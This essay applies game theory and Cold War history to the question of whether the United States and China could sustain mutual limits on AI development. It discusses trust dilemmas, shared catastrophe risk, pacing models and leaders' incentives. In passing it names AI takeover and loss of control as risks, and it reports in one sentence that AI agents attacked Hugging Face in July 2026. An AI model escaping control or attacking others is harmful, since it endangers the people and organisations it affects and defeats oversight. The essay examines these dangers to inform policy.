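Short timelines can also encourage restraint, as the slowdown appeal suggests. If dangerous systems arrive soon, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control them, so a race looks worse to both sides. If this fear lowers the value of mutual racing from 1 to 0.5 and the value of racing alone from 5 to 4.5, the critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. A government with a one-year median timeline and a one-year response lag, which narrowly preferred to cheat before, now prefers to keep the limit. Restraint survives until its median timeline drops below about nine months.

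A short timeline encourages restraint only if the government that expects AI soon also fears it. On 13 September, Trump acknowledged that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology but said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never materialise, according to Yeni Şafak. His remark in November that AI "may be too super" may mean he has since become more worried. If he has not, and he believes the winner will emerge soon, a short timeline gives Washington a reason to hurry but no comparable reason to hold back.

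## Models in which shared risk sustains restraint

In the basic repeated game, a government keeps to a limit because it fears its rival's response. Shared risk gives it another reason for restraint, because it would suffer from a disaster it caused, whatever its rival did next.

### What a shared disaster does to the payoffs

Suppose that racing by either government risks an accident that hurts both, and that each expects to lose c points in any period when at least one races. Racing alone is then worth 5 − c, mutual racing 1 − c and holding back alone −c. Mutual restraint is still worth 3.

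If c is below 2, racing is still the better choice in a single round, but a breach is less tempting than before. The critical discount factor becomes (2 − c)/4, or 0.25 when c is 1. If c is above 2, a government that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, even if they will never deal with each other again.

A government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since 1 − c is more than −c. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer restraint. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game. In a single round, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability of at least 1/(c − 1). That threshold is one in two when c is 3, one in four when c is 5 and one in ten when c is 11.

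This assumes that one racer is enough to cause the disaster. If development becomes reckless only when both sides compete, c reduces only the payoff from mutual racing. Racing against a restrained rival is still worth 5, so the temptation to race remains however large c is. If c is above 1, holding back alone is also better than mutual racing, and the game becomes chicken. Each government would give way to a rival that was certain to race, so each gains more by convincing the other that it will never stop than by building trust.

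### The case that the race is a trust problem

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from what advocates of a US race assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. On those premises, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

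The argument ties the size of the prize to the size of the danger. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep pace, so only a very rapid jump would give a decisive advantage. Such a jump would also leave engineers the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. A prize w large enough to break a limit under the earlier condition in q and w would therefore tend to come with a large c.

In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification can be far from perfect, because it only has to keep each state's confidence that its rival is holding back above a threshold, which falls as racing becomes more dangerous.

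They also describe a case in which fear of disaster isn't enough to sustain restraint. The United States thinks that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds the system even though it takes the danger of extinction seriously. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

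These models assign a low value to racing alone because they assume that states want only security. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might rank racing alone above mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs one at a time. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 to account for several independent dangers, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and preventive war. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the danger of takeover. A race would also leave less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before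 the next.

Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The winner might need to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

The resulting game is not quite a trust dilemma, because racing and restraint are both worth 3 against a restrained rival. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race in a single round. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the order of the payoffs matters more than the numbers, but the tie is part of that order. If they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone because of the danger, restraint would be the better reply to restraint.

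These changes do more to support restraint in a repeated game. The critical discount factor falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when mutual racing becomes more dangerous. It falls to 0 when racing alone becomes less valuable, so any concern for the future is enough to sustain the limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to do so. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back.

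### How dangerous racing has to be

The model by Abraham and colleagues, introduced earlier without its cost of catastrophe, gives an exact condition. In the single-round version, a country that accelerates alone improves its odds of building AGI first from 1/2 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. If either country accelerates, both pay the cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

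(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. With the earlier values of 1/4 for x and 100 for A − B, c has to exceed 25. A 25% chance of a disaster that costs 100 points would just reach that level.

Repeated play lowers the requirement. Grim trigger sustains the slower pace if

c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D),

where p is again the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With the earlier numbers and a 20% chance of arrival per round, the limit just failed when c was 0, and any cost above 0.2 now saves it. With a 50% chance of arrival, c has to exceed 12.5, half of what a single round requires. A breach improves the cheater's odds only until the rival responds, but the race it starts makes the eventual AGI dangerous whoever builds it.

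In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a prohibition. In the paper's model, two states choose once between pausing and racing. A state that pauses takes every precaution and may still be the first to build a superintelligence, but racing improves its odds of being first. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so W is how much better a safe win is than a safe loss. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's odds of winning.

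Their formulas give two thresholds for C when neither state is ahead. Above the lower threshold, a state pauses if its rival does, and above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
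| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold both states race, and between the two thresholds they face a trust problem. A smaller prize and greater uncertainty make a pause easier to sustain. The lower thresholds are not demanding, since many people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

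When one state has a lead, the leader can pause while the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader's advantage is a third larger than the boost that racing gives. Subversion then occurs if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which it considers worth the danger, while the leader is likely enough to win safely that it won't take the same risk. Once C is above 3.6, the laggard pauses too. Subversion is a concern for a limit between the United States and China if Washington is ahead and Beijing thinks it can catch up.

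The game is played only once, so neither state can punish the other later. The model therefore leaves out the reciprocity that might stop the laggard from racing.

### Keeping pace with safety

In the models so far, a state either races or holds back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

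There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is past the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing system stays unsafe until the threshold rises to its level.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises, where α is larger than β. When the firms pace, both advance along the threshold at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh measure danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing as valuable as it is under the actual risk. Their main theorem divides the possibilities into three regions.

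| Effective hazard | Can racing last? | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is how much faster both firms' profits grow when they race than when they pace. If the disaster rate is below this cutoff, the firms are better off racing together, so neither has a reason to slow down. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the disaster rate is above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so endless racing cannot be stable.

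In their example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both outcomes are possible. If its rival always races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. If the rival would also pace once it caught up, the firm gets more by slowing down.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range of risk in which both outcomes are possible is wider when each player's progress does more harm to the other. If the model applied to the United States and China, their rivalry would put them in a wide middle range, where the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

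Even in the right region, whether the firms pace depends on where they start. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices too much growth and leaves the firms exposed to disaster in the meantime. The firms then keep racing under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

Grim trigger can support pacing, as it supports restraint in the ordinary repeated game. If the danger never rises above the upper cutoff, racing is a firm's best reply to a racing rival, so the threat to race is believable. Grim trigger then supports pacing exactly when each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing. This condition is mild because each firm sees the other's speed and can respond at once, so a cheater has no time to build a lead.

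In this model, faster safety research favours pacing because it reduces the extra growth that racing brings. But if the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

### When patience matters

In the standard repeated game, restraint requires patience. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater patience generally favours pacing too, but not if the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold. Let λ be this constant rate of disaster and r the discount rate, which is higher for a less patient firm. Relative to initial profits, permanent pacing is worth 1 / [r − g(α − β)] and permanent racing is worth 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]. Because r appears in both denominators, it cancels when the two are compared, and pacing is at least as good as racing whenever λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). The upper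 cutoff does not depend on r either.

If the danger grows as capability moves further above the threshold, racing makes systems more dangerous over time, and a patient firm gives that later danger more weight. The table uses the parameters of the example above, with risk rising steadily from zero, and changes only the discount rate.

| Discount rate (r) | Effective hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
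| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing only |

With a constant risk of 0.9, both outcomes would be possible at all three discount rates. Whether patience helps make a limit on AI possible therefore depends partly on how the danger grows with capability. If systems become dangerous all at once at some capability level, even impatient players have a reason to stop short of it, but if each step adds a little danger, an impatient player may keep going.

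Patience matters again when firms can hide their progress. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a lag L, because companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. Profits and risk also arise only on release. A firm can race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even after its rival starts racing in response.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at every lag, because a firm would not race even if it could never be detected. In between, if the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing can last only up to a maximum lag, at which racing undetected and later facing retaliation is worth exactly as much as pacing. With α, β and g as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, the model's formula gives the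 following limits, in the model's units of time.

| Constant risk (λ) | Longest hidden lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The units of the lag don't correspond to months or years, so only the relative sizes of the limits are meaningful. Raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained seven times as long. At a constant risk of 0.9, that limit is 1.4 when the discount rate is 1.5, but only 0.24 when the rate is 7. Patience therefore helps sustain pacing even under constant risk when a firm can cheat unseen. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag. The section "What could lengthen the horizon" considers such measures.

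The players in this model are firms that maximise profit, and the suggestion that the results might apply to competition between the United States and China appears only in a footnote. The model also leaves out two things that matter for states. No firm can win outright, so a breach brings extra profits but never a decisive advantage. Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas governments would have to guess, a problem discussed in "What models of environmental treaties show".

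### How people race when unsafe choices carry a risk

The models assume that players weigh the danger correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to risk in a race. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with an 80% chance of another round after the fifth and each later one.

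The more often participants chose unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had recorded in advance their prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, but unsafe choices were about as common at 90% as at 60%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

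The main findings come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had just done so. When a participant had just played safely and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%. Participants who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

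The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both participants had just played safely, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead disappeared or reversed.

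The setback in this experiment hit only the person who had taken the risk, so the results do not show whether people hold back to avoid a disaster that would hurt both. A rival's last move seems to have mattered more to these participants than whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, which suggests that the danger may have to be very visible to influence decisions. If governments behaved similarly, a small breach by one could provoke the other to race even though both knew that racing was dangerous.

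### When one government doubts the danger

Shared risk restrains a government only to the extent that the government believes in it. Suppose Washington puts the cost c at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3. In a single round, Washington prefers to race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but if it knows Washington's view, it expects Washington to race and races too. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome.

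Repeated dealings make the disagreement less damaging. With c at 1, Washington's critical discount factor is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so even a mild fear of disaster helps if Washington also expects that abandoning its own restraint would end Beijing's. Shared risk can therefore make up for some weakness in the shadow of the future, and vice versa.

A government may also believe in the danger but expect to avoid it. Abraham and colleagues note that one country might be better able to shift the risk onto others, and that countries might interpret the same evidence differently, but they leave both possibilities for later work. A government might, for example, trust its own laboratories and think its rival's are careless. It would then see no danger in racing alone, which would still be worth 5, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. The risk would deter it only because a breach would provoke the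 careless rival to race as well. If the rival's racing would lower the government's payoff by c points, the critical discount factor is 2/(4 + c). That is lower than 1/2, but restraint again depends on future dealings.

A state that considers its rival careless would fear holding back alone even more, because the careless rival would then be the only one racing. A strong belief in the danger of AI can thus become a reason to try to build it first.

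Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise how harmful it would be to lose control of AI. They cite public warnings by researchers, opinion polls, Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. The trend has not been steady, though. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his remarks about the risks, described earlier, have been inconsistent.

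Accidents could persuade both governments that racing is dangerous. But after agents built with OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Beijing could conclude either that advanced AI is hard for anyone to control or that American companies are careless with it.

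## Windows of opportunity and vulnerability in the Cold War

Fear of a shared disaster can make rivals hold back, but a government that expects to be weaker relative to its rivals next year has a reason to act this year. Political scientists such as Stephen Van Evera call these situations windows. A state has a window of opportunity when it holds an advantage it expects to lose. It faces a window of vulnerability when it expects a period of weakness that a rival could exploit.

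American leaders thought they saw windows of both kinds between 1945 and 1983, and declassified records show what they considered doing about them.

### Why a shift in power makes promises hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational states should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may still fight. First, each knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has an incentive to mislead. Second, they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer. A shift in power creates this commitment problem.

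In an example that follows Fearon's reasoning but uses invented numbers, two states dispute something worth 1 point a year. Both have a yearly discount factor of 0.9, so owning it for ever is worth 10 points. The leading state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, the winner keeps the prize for ever, and the leader loses 2 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 points to the leader.

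Now suppose that the rival is catching up, and that in a year the leader's chance of winning will be only 40%. This year the rival can offer at most all of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year it will concede no more than the leader could then get by fighting, which is 4 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 at today's value. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, less than attacking now, so the leader attacks. Both would have done better if the rival could have bound itself to give the leader 70% of the prize for ever. But the leader knows that the rival will want to break any such promise once it is stronger.

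If the leader's chance of winning falls by three points a year for ten years, the total shift is the same, but the leader never attacks, because waiting is worth up to 5.2 in the first year. With these numbers, the leader attacks only if its chance will drop by more than about 5.6 points within a year. If its losses from war would be 6 points or more, it never attacks, however fast the shift. Patience makes an attack more likely, as it did when one breach could win a lasting prize. A less patient leader, with a discount factor of 0.8, would attack only if the drop exceeded 17.5 points.

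Robert Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising side "is certain to want to renege". He found the same mechanism in preventive wars, which a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger, and in pre-emptive attacks, where striking first brings an advantage. It also appears when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A limit on AI is a bargain of this last kind, since its terms help to decide who will be stronger when the two governments next negotiate.

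The standard models give a rising state no reason to start a war, because it expects to be stronger later. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that some weak but rising states have fought anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

The commitment problem can also undo a limit without a war, if Washington expects Beijing to abandon the limit after catching up.

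### The American monopoly, 1945–54

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed putting the technology under an international authority. It would inspect every country, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

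The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear programme first and trust the United States to disarm later. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Moscow thought the plan would obstruct its programme while leaving the Americans a way to keep their arsenal. The Soviet Union refused to support it. The commitment problem lay with the stronger side, which could not prove that it would disarm once its rival had given up the means to compete.

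Some Americans drew the opposite lesson, that the United States should use its advantage before it disappeared. An advantage of this kind is called a "wasting asset", a phrase the historian Marc Trachtenberg later used in the title of his study of American strategy between 1949 and 1954. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions.

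In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force soon suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. Dwight Eisenhower, Truman's successor, wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favorable moment. By the end of 1954, his administration had officially rejected preventive war.

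Moral revulsion was one reason. Another was that the monopoly gave the United States less military advantage than one might expect from its number of bombs. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

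The shift in power sped up the arms race. The Soviet test came months, if not years, earlier than most Americans had predicted, and it hastened Truman's decision in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. From February to April that year, a State Department team led by Paul Nitze drafted the strategy paper NSC-68, as *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. The paper warned that the Soviet Union might have 200 bombs by mid-1954, rejected preventive war, and called for a rapid military build-up.

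### The test moratorium, 1958–61

In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors, so each government's restraint depended on the others'. The arrangement lasted almost three years, although Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound.

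On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Moscow had been preparing while it was still negotiating. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks later but needed nearly eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. In March 1962, President John F. Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

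The episode fits the simple repeated game better than the version in which a single breach can be decisive. The Soviet Union gained a head start, but its rival could respond, and both sides soon had reason to stop testing again. In August 1963, the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which covered only tests that each side could check for itself. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests, which instruments of the time could not reliably tell from earthquakes.

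### Planning against China's bomb, 1963–64

By then Washington was also worrying about a third country, China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace American thinking about attacking China's nuclear programme. In January 1963, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable".

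That April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make Beijing accept a test ban, from propaganda and blockades to air strikes on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic", partly because there was no guarantee that China would keep an agreement it signed under duress. The Joint Chiefs thought force was more likely to work if the Soviet Union helped or at least approved.

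Kennedy therefore sought Soviet help. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that officials discussed an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities at a White House meeting on 21 June 1963 (National Security Archive, *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities*, 2014). In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

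Other plans had practical problems. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to such distant sites without being shot down. In December, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then questioned whether the window mattered. In October 1963, he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He expected Beijing to remain cautious. In an April 1964 study, he found that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years, might miss undiscovered sites, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan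 or US bases. He also found that China would probably rebuild underground.

CIA director John McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) notes that at a lunch on 15 September 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the exact date of China's nuclear test did not matter to his policy because he knew the test was inevitable. Bundy's memorandum of the same day, which Burr highlights in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, records a preference for letting the test go ahead over an unprovoked American attack. Burr and Richelson add that the administration wanted to avoid a confrontation during an election campaign. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

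American analysts had been wrong about both the bomb's fuel and the date of the test. A plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, but the analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. In August they concluded that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that made the bomb's fuel.

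China's bomb also harmed American interests less than Kennedy had feared. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

### Parity and the limits of 1972

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen long-range land-based missiles, but by 1972 it had more than the United States. That May the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with about 1,050, but American forces had more warheads and bombers.

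Rough equality made arms limits easier to accept. When one side is far ahead, a freeze keeps the other side behind, and equal limits take away the leader's advantage. The 1963 test ban, agreed when the United States was well ahead, shows that unequal rivals can still accept more modest limits.

Parity did not end the debate over the value of nuclear superiority. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the 1972 agreements for Nixon, suggested in 1974 that superiority was meaningless. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and worried that the Soviet Union would gain the advantage (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy during the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority.

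The 1972 freeze on missile launchers also shifted the arms race to warheads, which it did not limit. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Ronald Reagan set up under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, noted that negotiators had counted launchers partly because satellites could see them. But the limits encouraged both sides to build large missiles with many warheads, which could threaten the other's silos.

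### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared that a window of vulnerability had already opened. TIME's *Closing a Window, Slowly* described this as a belief that larger and more accurate Soviet missiles would soon leave America's land-based missiles vulnerable to a first strike. An American president who had lost those missiles might have to choose between surrendering and attacking Soviet cities, which would lead to the destruction of American cities.

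The Scowcroft Commission agreed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all 1,047 American silos with only part of its land-based force, but it looked at all the forces on both sides.

| Forces in 1983 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| Warheads on those missiles | about 2,150 | over 5,000 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 568 | 950 |
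| Warheads on those missiles | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 |
| Strategic bombers | about 330 | about 150 |

Each side had roughly 7,000 missile warheads, but about 70% of the American ones were on submarines, which are very hard to find at sea. Bombers and silos also protected each other. If Soviet submarines hit bomber bases as soon as possible, the United States would have more than 15 minutes to launch its land-based missiles before warheads launched from Soviet territory reached the silos. If Moscow delayed the submarine attack so that everything struck at once, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off.

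The Commission concluded that silo vulnerability was not urgent enough to require closely spaced new silos or a missile defence, although the existing silos might not remain reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century. It recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in these existing silos, and Reagan endorsed the plan on 19 April 1983, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. The New Yorker's *Notes and Comment* (1983) complained that the Commission had "erased" the problem it was meant to solve.

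Air & Space Forces Magazine called the thesis of an American window of vulnerability "exclusively Western" and found no Soviet authority who supported it. But Moscow also had reason to worry. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board listed the vulnerability of Soviet nuclear forces to an American surprise attack among the origins of a Soviet "war scare" in the early 1980s. Both superpowers therefore feared a first strike in the same years, and neither launched one.

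### Do states jump through windows?

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow subtitled his 1984 paper *Windows of opportunity* "Do states jump through them?" In these Cold War cases, they did not. The United States made no preventive strike on the Soviet Union or China, and the Soviet Union did not attack the American silos. But there are only a handful of cases, and in each one success was doubtful or retaliation could have been terrible. Israel did strike when the risks looked smaller. In June 1981, it bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

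The evidence on arms races is less reassuring. The Soviet test of 1949 hastened American work on the hydrogen bomb, and fear of a window of vulnerability strengthened the case for the MX missile. A limit on AI could fail in the same way if each government built faster because it feared the other's next move, even if neither considered an attack.

### What carries over to AI

Cold War shifts in power were slow compared with AI progress. China took nearly ten years to go from Mao Zedong's decision to build nuclear weapons in January 1955 to its first nuclear test, and the Soviet missile build-up took two decades. By METR's measure, the length of the software tasks AI can complete now doubles every few months. Nobody knows how much these gains change military power, but if they changed it quickly, the leading state would have less time to find out whether its rival would keep its promises.

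Nuclear retaliation would still make an open war between the United States and China ruinous, as it would have between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the threat of retaliation may not deter a covert cyberattack on a data centre, which the attacker could deny or pass off as an accident. An attacker might also hope that AI would weaken its victim's ability to retaliate, which would make even the damage from an open war uncertain.

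Software is also harder to count than missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show which model its chips are training. American intelligence had a similar problem in 1964, when photographs showed the buildings at Baotou and Lanzhou but analysts misjudged what was happening inside them. If Washington or Beijing made such a mistake about AI, it could overlook a real project or sabotage a harmless one. Like the launcher freeze, a cap on compute would limit the part that outsiders can see and push competition elsewhere, in this case towards better algorithms.

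Washington's chip controls on China have a precedent in its response to China's bomb. Burr and Richelson report that the Johnson administration, having decided not to attack the nuclear programme, looked for ways to delay it through trade controls. The chip controls, which serve a similar purpose, may slow China, but they also give Beijing reason to expect that the United States will use its lead to keep China behind. That makes an American offer of mutual restraint harder to trust.

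*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. This is the most extreme version of the numerical example, in which the side about to fall behind expects its chance of winning to drop almost to zero. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in their argument about attacks on an unfinished project.

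CNAS's doubts that AGI would quickly bring usable power weaken the parallel, because a slower shift gives a rival less reason to strike. Xiao's criticism of the race narrative goes further. In Fearon's model, two states fight over a prize that one of them must lose. If Xiao is right that one side's gain is not simply the other's loss, a rival's rise harms the leader less than the model assumes. But this would reduce the leader's incentive to strike only if Washington agreed with Xiao, and Trump's talk of a race with a single winner suggests that it does not.

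## Leaders, elections and regime type

Trump's belief that AI is a race with a single winner will matter less after 20 January 2029, when his second and last term ends. The calculations so far gave Washington and Beijing one discount factor each, treating each country as a single actor with an indefinite future. But individual leaders decide whether to keep a limit, and a leader who expects to leave office before the punishment comes has less reason to fear it.

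### Whose future counts

If a leader cares only about what happens while in office, the leader's discount factor is the country's δ multiplied by m, the chance of staying in office for another period. With δ at 0.9 and the usual payoffs, restraint requires m to be at least 56%. A leader with an even chance of losing office in the next period has a discount factor of 0.45 and would break the limit.

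Few leaders are that selfish, and some care about their place in history. The people around them also have longer careers. A party hopes to govern after its present leader has gone, and officials resist sudden changes. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) cites Rodrigo Duterte, who as president of the Philippines announced a shift away from the United States and towards China. The shift did not happen, partly because the American alliance was so ingrained in the Philippine bureaucracy.

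All of this amounts to a leader giving some weight, h, to what the country gets after he leaves. In his last period in office, a breach gains 2 points now and costs the country 2 points in every later period, so he keeps the limit if

h ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

The table shows the smallest sufficient weight when a point received a year from now is worth 0.8 points today. In the last column, the successor has a 50% chance of abandoning the limit immediately, whatever the outgoing leader does.

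| Response lag | Successor is sure to keep the limit | Successor may abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 50% |
| Six months | 12% | 24% |
| Three months | 6% | 11% |

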